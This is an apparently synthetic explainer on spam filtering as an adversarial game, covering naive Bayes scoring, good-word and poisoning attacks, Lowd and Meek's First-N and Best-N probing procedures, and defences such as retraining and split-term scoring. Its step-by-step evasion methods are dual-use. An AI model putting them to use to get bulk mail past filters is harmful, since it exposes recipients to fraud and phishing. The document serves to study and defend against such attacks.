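# Spam filters and spammers as an adversarial game: how messages and images are built to evade statistical detection

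## What a spam filter measures and what a spammer must preserve

Spam is unwanted email sent in bulk to people who have no connection with the sender. A spam filter is a program that recognises spam and keeps it out of the inbox. The first filters searched for telltale phrases, and spammers soon learned to misspell or avoid them. Programmers then turned to classifiers, programs that learn from sorted examples how spam differs from legitimate mail, which filter designers call *ham*. Spammers began to write with the classifier in mind as well as the reader. *Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2006), a review of the research up to that time, includes this contest in its definition of spam, which the sender means to arrive "notwithstanding measures to prevent its delivery".

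Sending spam costs so little that a campaign can be profitable with one response per ten thousand recipients, or even fewer. A spammer can therefore lose most messages to filters and stay in business. But the messages that arrive must still get some recipients to respond, which limits what a spammer can do to evade the filters.

### Modules, scores and a threshold

A working filter usually consists of several modules. Fumera, Pillai and Roli (2006), in *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images*, describe the ones common on mail servers: lists of blocked and trusted senders, a check for anomalies in the header (the technical lines that record a message's origin and route), a comparison with stored signatures of known spam, analysis of the text, and a check on whether links lead to known spammer sites. The designer can run the modules in parallel and combine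 their scores, or run them in stages so that the slow modules handle only the messages that the fast ones couldn't classify confidently.

SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, has a large set of if-then rules, each with a score. It sums the scores of the rules that a message triggers and, by default, labels the message as spam if the sum passes 5 points. Some rules have negative scores, so signs that a message is legitimate can bring its total back below the threshold. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2007), in *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images*, tested an add-on that uses optical character recognition (OCR) to read the text in attached pictures and adds 3 points if it finds a word from a list of suspicious ones. Those 3 points alone are too few to get a message labeled as spam. When the researchers distorted the pictures until the add-on caught nothing, the filter's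 other rules, in the fullest configuration, still caught at least three quarters of the spam.

Large mail services follow the same plan with more layers. Microsoft divides the filtering in Defender for Office 365, its protection service for business mail, into four phases. The first blocks mail from network addresses and domains with a bad reputation. The second checks the sender, including whether the message came from the domain in its address and whether the recipient normally corresponds with this person. The third examines links, wording, and attachments, which the service opens in a sandbox (an isolated computer) to observe what they do. The fourth takes place after delivery, when the service checks links again as the reader clicks them and removes messages later found to be malicious.

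### The naive Bayes score

A spammer can rewrite a message's text for free, whereas a new server or domain takes money and effort. The classic filter module for text is the naive Bayes classifier, whose arithmetic is simple enough to work through by hand.

For each message the filter needs the odds of spam, that is, the probability that the message is spam divided by the probability that it is ham, given the words in it. Bayes' theorem splits these odds into the prior odds (the ratio of spam to ham in the mail as a whole) and a likelihood ratio (how much likelier this exact set of words is in spam than in ham). Nobody can measure that likelihood ratio directly, because hardly any message recurs word for word. The classifier therefore assumes that within spam, and likewise within ham, each word turns up independently of the others. The assumption is false, hence "naive", but it allows the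 designer to multiply together one ratio per word, and anyone with a pile of sorted mail can count those. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, as Lowd and Meek show in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*:

log [P(spam | message) ÷ P(ham | message)] = log [P(spam) ÷ P(ham)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) ÷ P(word | ham)]

The term before the sum is the prior. Each term inside the sum is a *word weight*: the logarithm of how much likelier the word is in spam than in ham. Words commoner in spam have positive weights. A word commoner in ham has a negative weight and makes the message look legitimate, and the literature calls it a *good word*. The filter blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. (The full version also has a term for each vocabulary word that the message lacks, which the example below leaves out.)

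In this example, a filter with invented weights scores the message "Cheap watches, order today". Six in ten incoming messages are spam, so the prior is the natural logarithm of 0.6 ÷ 0.4, about 0.4. The owner wants to block only mail that is at least 99% certain to be spam, so the threshold is the natural logarithm of 0.99 ÷ 0.01, about 4.6.

| Term | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | +0.4 | 0.4 |
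| cheap | +2.1 | 2.5 |
| watches | +1.9 | 4.4 |
| order | +0.8 | 5.2 |
| today | +0.3 | 5.5 (blocked) |
| meeting | −0.6 | 4.9 (still blocked) |
| Thursday | −0.8 | 4.1 (let through) |

The original four words give a total of 5.5, or a 99.6% probability of spam, and the filter blocks the message. The spammer then leaves the advertisement unchanged but adds "meeting" and "Thursday" at the bottom. Each word is only about twice as common in ham as in spam, but together they lower the total to 4.1. That is still a 98% probability of spam, but it is low enough for the message to get through.

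The sum does not depend on whether the words belong together, so the added words need not make sense. Lowd and Meek measured how many such words it takes to get real spam past a trained filter.

*A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) is credited as the first use of naive Bayes against spam. Besides individual words, its filter used some 35 phrases, such as "FREE!", and about 20 other features, including the type of domain the sender used, the hour of arrival and the share of odd characters in the subject line. On a small test set, the filter caught 94.3% of the junk using words alone. With the added features, it caught 98.3% and blocked no legitimate mail. The researchers then trained it on a year of one user's mail and ran it on the following week's messages. It caught 36 of 45 junk messages and wrongly blocked 3 of 177 legitimate ones, one of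 which was spam that somebody had forwarded for the user to look at.

The idea spread among programmers after Paul Graham's essay *A Plan for Spam* (2002). Graham later told the interviewer Haskins that the concept was not new and that the essay contributed a variant that worked well and was easy to build. The filter starts from two collections of about 4,000 messages each, one of spam and one of ham, and calculates for every word the probability that a message containing it is spam. For a new message, it combines only the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from a neutral 0.5. On Graham's own mail, it missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate messages. The counts also showed that the HTML code for bright red was as strong a sign of spam as any pornographic term, which a person would hardly have thought of.

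One spam that did get through happened to contain "perl", "python", "scripting" and "morris", all common in the mail of a programmer with a friend named Morris. Graham noted that for most other people those words would have been neutral and the message would probably have been caught. Which words help a spam get through therefore depends on the mail that trained the filter. The limit of fifteen words is another weakness. If eight of the fifteen have a spam probability of 0.01 and seven have 0.99, the combined probability is 1%, however much more spam-like text the message contains.

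### Why filters let doubtful mail through

A filter can make two kinds of mistake. A *false positive* is a legitimate message that the filter marks as spam, and a *false negative* is a spam message that it lets through. The reader can usually dismiss a false negative with a glance and a keystroke. A false positive may also do very little harm if the message is an airline's promotional letter, but it may be a spouse's request to come home at once (one of Cormack's examples), and the recipient may never learn that the message existed.

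Graham considered losing a legitimate message ten times as harmful as receiving a spam. He added that the better a filter works, the less often people check their spam folder, so its rare mistakes become more dangerous. In *"In vivo" spam filtering*, Fawcett reports that the technical chief of the filtering company BrightMail argued that blocking even a little legitimate mail defeats the purpose of filtering, because users must then go back to reading the spam folder.

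In decision theory, this asymmetry determines the threshold for blocking a message. Suppose one false positive does as much harm as *C* false negatives, and the filter gives a message the probability *p* of being spam. Blocking is then worthwhile only if *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) is greater than *C*. Sahami and colleagues required 99.9% certainty, which corresponds to a *C* of 999. Graham counted every occurrence of a word in ham twice, which Fawcett interprets as a *C* of 2. Figures so far apart suggest that nobody knows the true ratio, and Fawcett says only the user can judge it.

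Filter designers tend to be cautious about blocking legitimate mail. SpamAssassin's developers tuned its default scores so that the filter would block only about one legitimate message in 2,500. Even so, its manual describes the threshold of 5 as "quite aggressive", suggests 8 or 10 for an internet provider, and advises against deleting suspected spam automatically.

This caution makes the spammer's task easier. In the invented example, a filter that blocked everything more likely spam than ham would have a threshold of zero. The spammer would have to cancel all 5.5 points, which would take about eight words as good as "meeting" and "Thursday". Requiring 99% certainty reduces that to two. NIST's *spamasas*, a results sheet from the US standards agency, shows the trade-off for a real filter, SpamAssassin, on one private collection of 6,232 ham and 775 spam messages. With a threshold that blocked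 1% of the ham, about 4% of the spam got through. At 0.1% the figure was 20%, and at 0.01% it was about half. The last estimate is rough, since 0.01% of the ham is less than one message, but each step that protects legitimate mail clearly lets more spam through, even before any spammer tries to exploit it.

### The payload constraint

Every ordinary spam message has a *payload*, something it must deliver to be worth sending, such as an offer, a link, the bait for a fraud or malicious software. The spammer can change anything in the message as long as the payload still works on the reader. This *payload constraint* made Graham optimistic about content-based filters. Spammers had got round every other barrier, he argued, but "they have to deliver their message, whatever it is." Cormack similarly observes that because spam must carry a payload, the payload may help a filter identify it.

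How much disguise the constraint permits depends on the payload.

A spammer who links to an online shop can change the words around the link almost freely. Graham expected filters to reduce such spam to a greeting, an invitation to have a look, and a web address. The address has to work when the reader clicks on it, so the spammer cannot misspell it or bury it in noise. A filter can weight it like any other word or look it up in a list of spammer sites. The spammer can keep registering new addresses, but that costs money. Bland wording also attracts fewer buyers than a lurid sales pitch, so a disguise may leave the link working and still ruin the campaign.

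A spammer who sends share tips buys a little-traded share, urges thousands of readers to buy it, and sells when the price rises. Readers place their orders through their own brokers, so the message needs no web address, telephone number or even genuine reply address. The filter therefore lacks the evidence that exposes a shop's spam. But readers must be able to make out the company's name or stock-market symbol and copy it correctly, and a spelling mistake that would be harmless in "watches" could send the order to a different company. They can copy the symbol from a picture as easily as from text, and the picture can be ugly. Cormack describes a related trick in which the payload is an odd phrase, such as "platypus race", that sends curious readers to a search engine and from there to the spammer's page.

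Phishing messages, in which the sender poses as a bank or another trusted business to obtain passwords, cannot be distorted as much as other spam. Fumera and colleagues argued that phishing mail has to look as "clean" as possible to pass for the work of a reputable sender. Speckled backgrounds and broken words would alert the victim. However, genuine bank mail is ham, so a faithful copy of its wording already contains good words. The phisher does not control the bank's domain, so the sender's address and the link have to imitate the real ones, and filters look for that imitation. Microsoft gives the example of an address in which a Greek alpha replaces the Latin letter *a*.

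Disguising a word can also make a message easier to identify as spam. Fawcett collected spellings such as "v.ia.g.ra" and words split by meaningless HTML tags, which readers understand but simple keyword filters miss. Some filters began removing the extra characters and tags before analyzing the text, and counting them as signs of spam. Legitimate senders have little reason to write this way, so a retrained classifier can give the disguised word a higher weight than the plain one had.

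### The rules of the game

How well an attack or a defence works depends on conditions such as how much the spammer knows and how much time they have. A filter that stops one spammer may fail against another with more information or time.

The order of moves affects which side has the advantage. The filter's owner normally moves first by training and deploying the filter, and the spammer then writes messages to evade it. The spammer's advantage from moving second lasts only until the owner retrains the filter on new mail. The spammer then revises the message, so both sides benefit from acting quickly. Researchers who model the contest mathematically, as in a model published in 2004, have to specify the order of moves before they can calculate either side's best move.

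A spammer may know everything about a filter or almost nothing. Anyone can download SpamAssassin and read its default rules and scores. Graham held that a filter's designer should ask how well spammers would do if they knew exactly how it worked. Spammers who knew the method behind Graham's own filter would still not know its weights, since each user's mail would produce different ones. But Lowd and Meek point out that a spammer can approximate the weights by comparing word frequencies in spam, which is easy to get, with those in public collections of ordinary English.

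A spammer who does not know a filter's weights can sometimes infer them from its responses. In an *active attack*, the spammer does this by sending test messages and observing which ones the filter blocks, which normally requires an account behind the same filter. In a *passive attack*, the spammer gets no response and must guess which words will help. Some feedback is easier to get. Cormack notes that if a mail server does not reject a message, this alone may tell the sender that the address is valid and something about the filter in use. A service that accepts everything and files the spam in a separate folder reveals less. Microsoft removes some messages after delivery, which makes the feedback even less reliable, because a test message that reaches the inbox may later disappear.

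The attacks described so far are forms of *evasion*, in which the spammer changes a message so that a trained filter misclassifies it, without changing the filter. *Poisoning* changes what the filter learns by corrupting its training messages or their labels. This is possible because filters learn from the mail they receive. Under Graham's proposal, everything a user deleted as spam would join the spam collection, so spammers would be writing part of the training data. Suppose the user of the invented filter receives thousands of spam messages containing "meeting" and marks them as spam. At the next training, the weight of "meeting" rises from −0.6 towards zero and perhaps above it, and genuine invitations to meetings move closer to the threshold. A filter that pools reports from many users is also vulnerable to false reports from dishonest participants.

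A message sent only to test or poison a filter does not need to carry an offer or persuade a reader, so the payload constraint does not apply to it. A poisoning message can work even if it lands in the spam folder.

### Reaction and ordinary drift

Mail would change even if spammers ignored filters. Fawcett examined a spam archive for 2002 and found words that came and went in bursts, such as "nigeria" and "lagos" during a wave of bank-transfer frauds and "christmas" late in the year. In April 2003, advertisements for playing cards with pictures of wanted Iraqis filled inboxes, but once the campaign subsided, its vocabulary predicted little. Fawcett also combined the archive with another person's legitimate mail and estimated that spam made up between 67% and 99% of the total, depending on the week. In the naive Bayes sum, that range moves the prior by almost four points, more than any single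 word does in the example above.

Specialists in machine learning call such change *concept drift*, and a filter can follow much of it by retraining on recent mail. Drift, such as the change in mail at Christmas, happens regardless of the filter's weights, whereas a spammer's changes depend on them. Drift may raise or lower a message's score, but a spammer with good information makes only changes that lower it, and can search for the few words that lower it most. A weakness that affects one legitimate correspondent in a million has no practical importance under drift, but a spammer who finds it may exploit it in every message of the next campaign. Fawcett describes the spammer's aim as making the two classes, spam and legitimate mail, indistinguishable.

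Archived mail is therefore a poor guide to how a filter will perform. Researchers commonly divide a collection into ten parts, train the filter on nine and test it on the tenth, repeating this until each part has been used for testing. Cormack points out that this procedure assumes the characteristics of spam stay constant over time. It misses both drift and spammers' reactions to the filter being tested, since the people who wrote the archived spam had never encountered that filter. Lowd and Meek accept that nobody can know a filter's true effectiveness before deployment. They propose building attacks themselves and trying them on the filter first, as analysts of networks and cryptography do.

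## Adding innocent words: attacks on filters trained on Hotmail messages

A spammer can lower a message's total word weight by using fewer bad words or by adding good ones. Graham (2002), in *Will Filters Kill Spam?*, thought that only the first could work, and only if the spammer stopped using the bad words instead of disguising them.

### Hiding the bad words

Spammers find it hard to advertise without these words. Graham asked how anyone could pitch a mortgage without writing "mortgage", "rate" or "borrow". Many spammers kept the words and tried to stop the filter from recognising them. Graham-Cumming collected their tricks in *The Spammer's Compendium* (2003) while developing POPFile, a free mail sorter based on naive Bayes. The tricks included misspelling words and splitting them with HTML comments, which are notes in the code that mail programs do not display. The most elaborate trick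 cut the advertisement into vertical strips and placed each strip in its own table column. The strips lined up into ordinary sentences on screen, but a filter that processed the code from top to bottom found only fragments such as "ipl" and "niv".

Disguising a word can make it stronger evidence of spam. In Graham's own filter, "Viagra" had a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" had one of 0.9998 (Graham, 2003, *So Far, So Good*). The disguise raised the odds of spam from about 65 to 1 to about 5,000 to 1. Much of Graham's mail was about spam, so the correct spelling appeared unusually often in legitimate messages, and most people would see a smaller difference. A misspelling helps only until the filter has been trained on it, so a spammer has to be the first to use nearly every one.

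In *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, Graham-Cumming (2004) analyzed 28 million spam messages that the security company Sophos had gathered between July 2003 and April 2004. About 80% contained some kind of trick, but the share without any was growing, and the use of HTML comments to split words was declining. White text on a white background remained a popular way to insert good words that the reader would never see.

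### Guessing one person's good words

Graham expected added words to fail for two reasons. The filter counted only fifteen words, so no number of neutral words like "onion" could offset "viagra". The words innocent enough to offset it, such as the names of a person's friends or terms used in their work, differ from one recipient to the next. Spammers, Graham wrote, "have no way of figuring out what they are". In 2003 spammers were already adding random dictionary words and passages from books or news stories, and Graham found these had almost no effect.

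Graham-Cumming tried the attack on POPFile, which is an easier target in one respect because it counts every word in a message instead of a selection (*Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, Virus Bulletin, 2006). *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes two trials from 2004. In the first, a passive attack, Graham-Cumming added random words to a short spam message, and POPFile delivered only 0.04% of the resulting messages. In the second, an active attack, each message contained a web bug, a remote image whose download shows the sender that someone has opened the message. Graham-Cumming used these downloads to train a second Bayesian filter to recognize which added words were associated with successful delivery. After 10,000 messages to a single user, it had found a small set of words that could get spam through.

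The words support Graham's point about personal vocabulary. They included "Berkshire" and "Marriott", and in *spam classification breaker*, a discussion on a programmers' mailing list, Peters (2004) called these good words for Graham-Cumming but not for Peters. Sending ten thousand messages to get into one inbox is also impractical, and doing so does not help a spammer get into the next one.

But there are easier ways to learn what a person writes about. Another programmer in the same discussion suggested taking words from the web pages and public posts where a person's address appears, since spammers' programs already visit those pages to harvest addresses. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, replied that this worked too, though less well than the 10,000 messages. Around 40% of the uncommon words found near Graham-Cumming's own address were "pure ham". This was one inbox,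 and its owner had published far more than most people, but it shows that spammers have some way to find such words.

Peters had occasionally seen an even simpler method. The spammer replies to something the victim has posted on a public mailing list and quotes the post in full, so the victim supplies the good words. The filter lets the message through and the victim opens it, but the trick fails the payload constraint because, as Peters observed, a victim who finds an advertisement inside is more likely to be angry than to buy anything.

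### Words that suit everyone

A spammer who writes to millions of people needs words that work in most inboxes. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu tested whether common English words would work. They added between 10 and 400 words to a two-line spam message advertising a spyware remover, making 1,000 versions at each length. One series used random dictionary words, and the other used words from a list of common English words with the obviously spammy ones removed. They tested these messages against two free filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, trained on mail from the same 3,000 spam and 3,000 ham messages.

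CRM114 caught every version. Adding common words even pushed its scores further towards spam, perhaps because it uses sequences of words as well as single words, and a random string of common words contains unusual sequences. SpamBayes, which can also label a message "unsure", did much worse. With 50 common words added, it labelled 984 of the 1,000 versions unsure, and with 100 it classified 943 as ham. Dictionary words were much less effective. Adding 100 left most versions labelled unsure and none classified as ham. Wittel and Wu then added the original message to the training data, but 735 versions with 100 common words still passed as ham, as did all the versions with 200.

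Critics objected that the test message was unrealistic because it had a sender and a subject line but none of the routing information that real mail carries. Graham-Cumming notes that most Bayesian filters rely heavily on such header lines. With so little other evidence, the added words determined the outcome almost alone. Developers and users of SpamBayes also checked the result. Epler (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, looked up the 100 most common English words in a personal filter and found some of them very spammy and few more than slightly hammy. Meyer (2004), replying in the same discussion, repeated the experiment and saw 319 of 1,000 versions pass as ham with only 50 added words, where Wittel and Wu had seen none. However, Meyer's message scored 0.93 before any words were added, against 1.0 in the original test, so it needed a smaller drop in score to pass.

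There was also some evidence from real mail. Earlier that year Valin (2004), in *Some samples that fool spambayes*, had sent the developers a batch of spam, apparently from one spammer, that always got past the filter because it ended in a long run of good words. Neither these samples nor the test on one tiny message was enough to estimate how much ordinary spam the method would get through.

### The Hotmail experiment

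Their study measured this on a much larger scale, using messages that volunteers on Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service, had labeled as spam or legitimate. Lowd and Meek trained their filters on 500,000 messages from before May 2004 and tested them on 10,000 from the first week of that month, sent to different users. Each volunteer had labeled too few messages for a personal filter, so everyone shared one. That removes the main support for Graham's argument, because a shared filter has only one set of good words, and a spammer who finds them can use those words on every customer.

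They compared two kinds of filter, both of which add up word weights and compare the total with a threshold. Naive Bayes calculates each weight separately. A maximum entropy filter, now better known as logistic regression, adjusts all the weights together to fit the labels in the training data as closely as possible. It can therefore account for words that tend to occur together, and it was more accurate, letting through 31% less spam at the same rate of false positives.

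That rate was 10%, which no mail service would tolerate. Lowd and Meek attribute part of it to the volunteers, who sometimes mislabeled messages or disagreed about what spam was. They also tried 5% and found the filters easier to attack, as expected with a more cautious threshold. A real service, with far fewer false positives, would probably have been more vulnerable than their figures suggest.

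To compare the filters, the researchers put the weights on a common scale. For each filter, they found the blocked spam message with the median score and defined its distance from the threshold as 1. A word with a weight of −0.01 then moves this message 1% of the way to the threshold, and any list of words whose weights add up to −1 gets half of the blocked spam through. The strongest good feature had a weight of −0.13 in the naive Bayes filter and −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter.

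### Choosing words without feedback

The simplest passive attack is to add random words from a dictionary. Lowd and Meek averaged the weights of the roughly 23,000 dictionary words that their filters knew and found that the average was positive in both, so random words tended to make a message look more like spam. Adding 132 of them would double the median spam's distance above the naive Bayes threshold. Lowd and Meek's explanation is that most email was spam by then and much of it contained random words, so an obscure word in the training data had more likely come from another spammer's padding than from legitimate email. Such words had been roughly neutral in Graham's mail a year earlier.

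Common words did only slightly better. The researchers took the most frequent words from Reuters news articles, from written and spoken British English and from the discussion network Usenet. Getting half of the blocked spam through would have required adding between 845 and 2,110 of these words, depending on the source and the filter. Words that are common in legitimate writing are mostly common in spam too, so their weights are close to zero.

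Public text is more useful for estimating which words are common in ham but rare in spam. Lowd and Meek divided each word's frequency in the English collection by its frequency in a public archive of spam from April 2004 and kept the words with the highest ratios. The logarithm of this ratio uses substitute data to estimate the word's naive Bayes weight, with the sign reversed. The method cut the number of words needed to 112 for naive Bayes, using the Reuters articles, and to 149 for maximum entropy, using Usenet.

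The word list that worked best against each filter worked worst against the other. Beating maximum entropy took 735 words from the Reuters list, and beating naive Bayes took 257 from the Usenet list. A spammer who did not know which filter a service used could have chosen the spoken English list, which took 159 words for one filter and 256 for the other. Lowd and Meek calculated all these figures from average word weights and did not run the padded messages through the filters one by one.

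### Learning the weights from test messages

An active attacker can learn a good deal about the weights just from which messages the filter blocks. Lowd and Meek's method begins with a procedure called FindWitness:

1. Take one message that the filter lets through and one that it blocks.
2. Remove words from the legitimate message, one at a time, if they do not occur in the spam. Once none are left, add the words of the spam that are still missing.
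3. Send each version through the filter and stop when it blocks one.

The last two versions differ by a single word, but the filter blocks one and lets the other through. Both therefore usually score close to the threshold, where even a word with a small weight changes the result.

The First-N attack starts with the version of the message that the filter only just blocks. The spammer adds one word from the dictionary and sends the message. If it gets through, the word is good. Either way, the spammer takes the word out and tries the next one, stopping after finding as many good words as planned. In the invented filter with a threshold of 4.6, the barely blocked message might score 4.7. Adding "meeting", with a weight of −0.6, lowers the score to 4.1, and the filter lets the message through.

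First-N finds good words but doesn't identify the best ones. Best-N ranks them by testing them against bad words. The spammer first collects bad words in the same way, by adding words to the version that only just gets through and noting which ones cause the filter to block it. The spammer then adds a bad word, say "offer" with a weight of +0.6, to the barely blocked message, which raises its score to 5.3, and tries each good word against it. "Meeting" lowers the score to 4.7, still too high. "Thursday", at −0.8, lowers it to 4.5, and the message passes. The spammer now knows that "Thursday" is the stronger word, without having learned either weight.

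Each counterweight divides the good words into a stronger and a weaker group. If the stronger group contains at least as many words as the spammer wants, the spammer discards the weaker group. If it contains fewer, the spammer adds the whole stronger group to the final list and continues searching in the weaker one. The procedure ends when the list is full or when ten counterweights in a row have made no difference. In the second case, the spammer fills the remaining places with any good words still under consideration.

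The table shows how many words each attack needed to get half of the blocked spam through, and how many test messages it took to find them.

| Attack | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: test messages | Maximum entropy: words | Maximum entropy: test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive, best word list | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First-N | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Best-N | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

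The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes but easier to defeat once the spammer could test messages. Its accuracy came with some very large weights, which spammers look for in an active attack. When Lowd and Meek retrained the filter with a stronger penalty on large weights, each attack needed 60% to 100% more words. The filter was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes, and an even stronger penalty would have made it less accurate on ordinary mail.

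### The fewest changes to one message

First-N and Best-N produce word lists for a whole campaign. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied a related problem, in which the spammer wants to get one ideal advertisement past the filter by adding or removing as few words as possible. Disguising a word counts as removing it.

The search starts with a legitimate message that the filter accepts, treated as a heavily altered version of the advertisement. The spammer undoes every unnecessary alteration, then looks for any two alterations that a single new one can replace. The spammer repeats these steps until neither is possible without the filter blocking the message.

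Lowd and Meek proved that the result never has more than twice the minimum number of changes. Suppose a solution existed with fewer than half as many. To achieve the same effect with so few changes, its best change would have to lower the score by more than the spammer's two weakest changes combined. The spammer could then have replaced those two with that one, so the search would not have ended. Working out whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is, in general, computationally intractable, but the spammer doesn't need to do this for every word to defeat the filter. The number of test messages grows only polynomially with the number of words, so it stays manageable.

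With the dictionary, the attack on the Hotmail filters made a median of 23 changes for naive Bayes and 10 for maximum entropy. More than half of the solutions were within 17% of the minimum, and the worst exceeded it by 50%. The attack required a median of 261,000 test messages for naive Bayes and 119,000 for maximum entropy. Restricting the search to the 1,000 most common words reduced these numbers to about 25,000 and 10,000 and added only a few changes.

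These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker never found the initial pair of messages that differ by one word, which made up 16% of the runs against naive Bayes and 28% of those against maximum entropy. The attacker could change only the body of the message, and in these runs other features, such as the headers, determined the classification. Lowd and Meek expected a real spammer to get round this by changing the subject line or starting from a different pair.

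The proof also treats every change as equally harmful to the message, although deleting the product's name harms an advertisement far more than adding a stray word at the bottom. The researchers' general theory allows some changes to be more harmful than others, but they proved a guarantee for that case only for features that vary continuously, and a word is either present or absent. The twofold guarantee therefore leaves out much of the payload constraint.

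### When the test messages pay for themselves

Whether an active attack is worthwhile depends on how many inboxes share the filter. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million advertisements through, but thought 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. By that standard, the 3,083 messages First-N used are negligible for an attack on a service of Hotmail's size, although Graham-Cumming used about three times as many against one person. Wittel and Wu also expected a large organisation with a single filter configuration to be the easier target.

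Best-N is harder to justify. Against the maximum entropy filter, it took about 65,000 additional test messages to shorten the list from 20 words to 9, and a spammer who hides the words in white text gains little from a shorter list. Lowd and Meek thought a spammer could send fewer test messages, for example by testing only the words with the most extreme frequency ratios, and could test many words in parallel.

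Graham-Cumming argued that an active attack is trivial to stop because it fails without feedback. Mail programs can refuse to load remote images, and servers can stop reporting which messages they have rejected. These measures protect a personal filter but do little for a public webmail service, where the spammer can open an account and see which messages reach the inbox. They also don't stop the passive attack with 112 words, which needs no feedback.

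Making the filter's answers unreliable is another possible defense, but the spammer can work around it. If the filter makes random errors at a fixed rate, the spammer can repeat each test and go by the majority. If it makes them only near the threshold, where the spammer's test messages are, the spammer can infer from inconsistent answers that a message is close to the threshold, which is what FindWitness is meant to establish. Either defense also means deliberately misclassifying some of the users' own mail. Looking for lists of unrelated words is no more promising, since a spammer can search the web for ordinary paragraphs that are rich in the right words.

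### Retraining

The only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective was to retrain the filter often, so that good words lose their effect once spammers overuse them. They tested this by splitting their 10,000 test messages in half. They added random words from a list of 1,000 good ones to each spam message in the first half, stopping when the filter let the message through or after 100 words. They then retrained the filter on the original data plus these messages, which they duplicated to give them more influence, and attacked it with spam from the second half.

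Before retraining, the attack with the First-N list reduced the amount of spam blocked by 63% for naive Bayes and by 99.8% for maximum entropy. With the Best-N list, the reductions were 87% and 99.9%. After retraining, the attacks had practically no effect. In the worst of the four cases, the filter blocked 0.15% less spam than it had before the attack, and in the other three it blocked slightly more.

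This is a strong result for a narrow situation. The spammer kept using the same list after the filter had learned it, and the filter trained on thousands of labeled examples of the attack. The researchers also chose the number of duplicates that gave the best results on the test data, which makes the filter look somewhat better than it would be in practice. They call the study preliminary and write that they "assume (and hope!)" that a filter can be retrained faster than spammers can find new words. That is doubtful, because First-N found 100 good words with fewer than 1,000 test messages in more than 60% of runs. Spammers can also poison the data used for retraining, and Nelson found that controlling 1% of the training messages can be enough to make a filter unusable.

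### Scoring the parts of a message separately

Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks on Spam Filters*, looked for a defence that would not need to have seen the attack before. Good words work because they go into the same sum as the advertisement. The researchers therefore divided each message into parts, scored every part separately and treated the whole message as spam if at least one part was. The probability that a message is ham becomes the product of the probabilities for its parts:

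P(ham | message) = P(ham | part 1) × P(ham | part 2) × …

If one part is almost certainly spam, the product is close to zero, however innocent the others are.

Everything then depends on how the filter divides the message. The researchers tried four methods. The simplest cut the message in half, on the assumption that spammers put their good words at the beginning or end. The most successful, called split-term, sorted the words into spammy, neutral and hammy groups according to their frequencies in the training mail. Wherever a spammer puts the good words, they end up in the hammy group and leave the spammy one unchanged. (The other two methods compared the message with an average spam and an average ham.)

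The researchers tested these filters on 36,674 messages in date order, training on one batch and testing on the next. They added up to 500 good words to half of the spam and measured recall, the share of all spam that the filter caught. Recall fell from 0.986 to 0.567 for ordinary logistic regression and from 0.984 to 0.500 for naive Bayes. Since half of the spam was unaltered, a filter that caught all the unaltered spam and missed all the altered spam would have a recall of 0.5. Cutting the message in half helped somewhat, and recall fell from 0.972 to 0.673. With split-term, it fell only from 0.963 to 0.927.

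When there is no attack, split-term misses 3.7% of the spam, while logistic regression misses only 1.4%. The researchers set every filter so that one in ten of the messages it marked as spam was legitimate, so the experiment does not show how well the defence would work at the stricter settings of a real mail service.

The researchers also tried a more radical solution, ignoring good words altogether by discarding the neutral and hammy groups. The attack then had no effect, but the filter never caught more than about 76% of the spam. Good words help a filter recognize legitimate messages that contain a few suspicious terms. Without them, it has to be more lenient with all messages to avoid blocking these.

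Jorgensen and colleagues confirmed that retraining helps. When the training spam contained 30 or more good words, adding such words to a new message began to make the filter more likely to catch it. They stressed that retraining works only if spammers keep using the same words, and presented their own method as one that does not depend on this.

They also attacked their own defence, the filter that cuts messages in half, by placing three good words before and after every six words of the advertisement, so that both halves contained many good words. This reduced the filter's recall from 0.673 to 0.506. Such a message is harder to read, although a careful layout could keep the sales pitch legible.

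Split-term is unaffected by word order, but it is weaker against a spammer who knows how the filter was built. In the main experiment, only about a tenth of the added words were among the 500 features that the filters used, since a spammer would not normally know those features. The researchers then assumed a spammer who knew both the features and the training mail, and added every useful good word to every spam message. Recall fell to 0.74 for split-term and to 0.06 for logistic regression, and they considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes. They thought such complete knowledge unrealistic, but the mathematical model of 2004 relies on the same assumption to calculate the spammer's best choice of words.

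## Spam as a two-player game: the 2004 model and its successors

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues at the University of Washington described spam filtering as a mathematical game. One player trains the filter and the other writes the spam. Each has a set of moves, and every combination of moves has a payoff. Filter owners were rebuilding their filters by hand whenever spammers found a new trick, and the researchers wanted to automate part of that work.

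### The payoffs

Each player's payoff is an average over all the mail:

filter's utility = average of [value of the verdict − cost of measuring the message]

spammer's utility = average of [value of the verdict − cost of the changes]

The filter's owner gains from every correct verdict and loses from every mistake, most of all from a false positive. The model also subtracts the effort of measuring each feature, which is negligible for email but matters in fields such as counter-terrorism, where checking one feature can take a large staff. The spammer gains when a spam message gets through and loses something for every change made to it. Legitimate senders leave their messages as they are.

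These costs account for the spammer's need to keep the advertisement intact. The model can assign a different cost to each word change, whereas Lowd and Meek's factor-of-two guarantee assumes a uniform cost. A change that would ruin the advertisement can therefore have a cost greater than the value of delivering the message.

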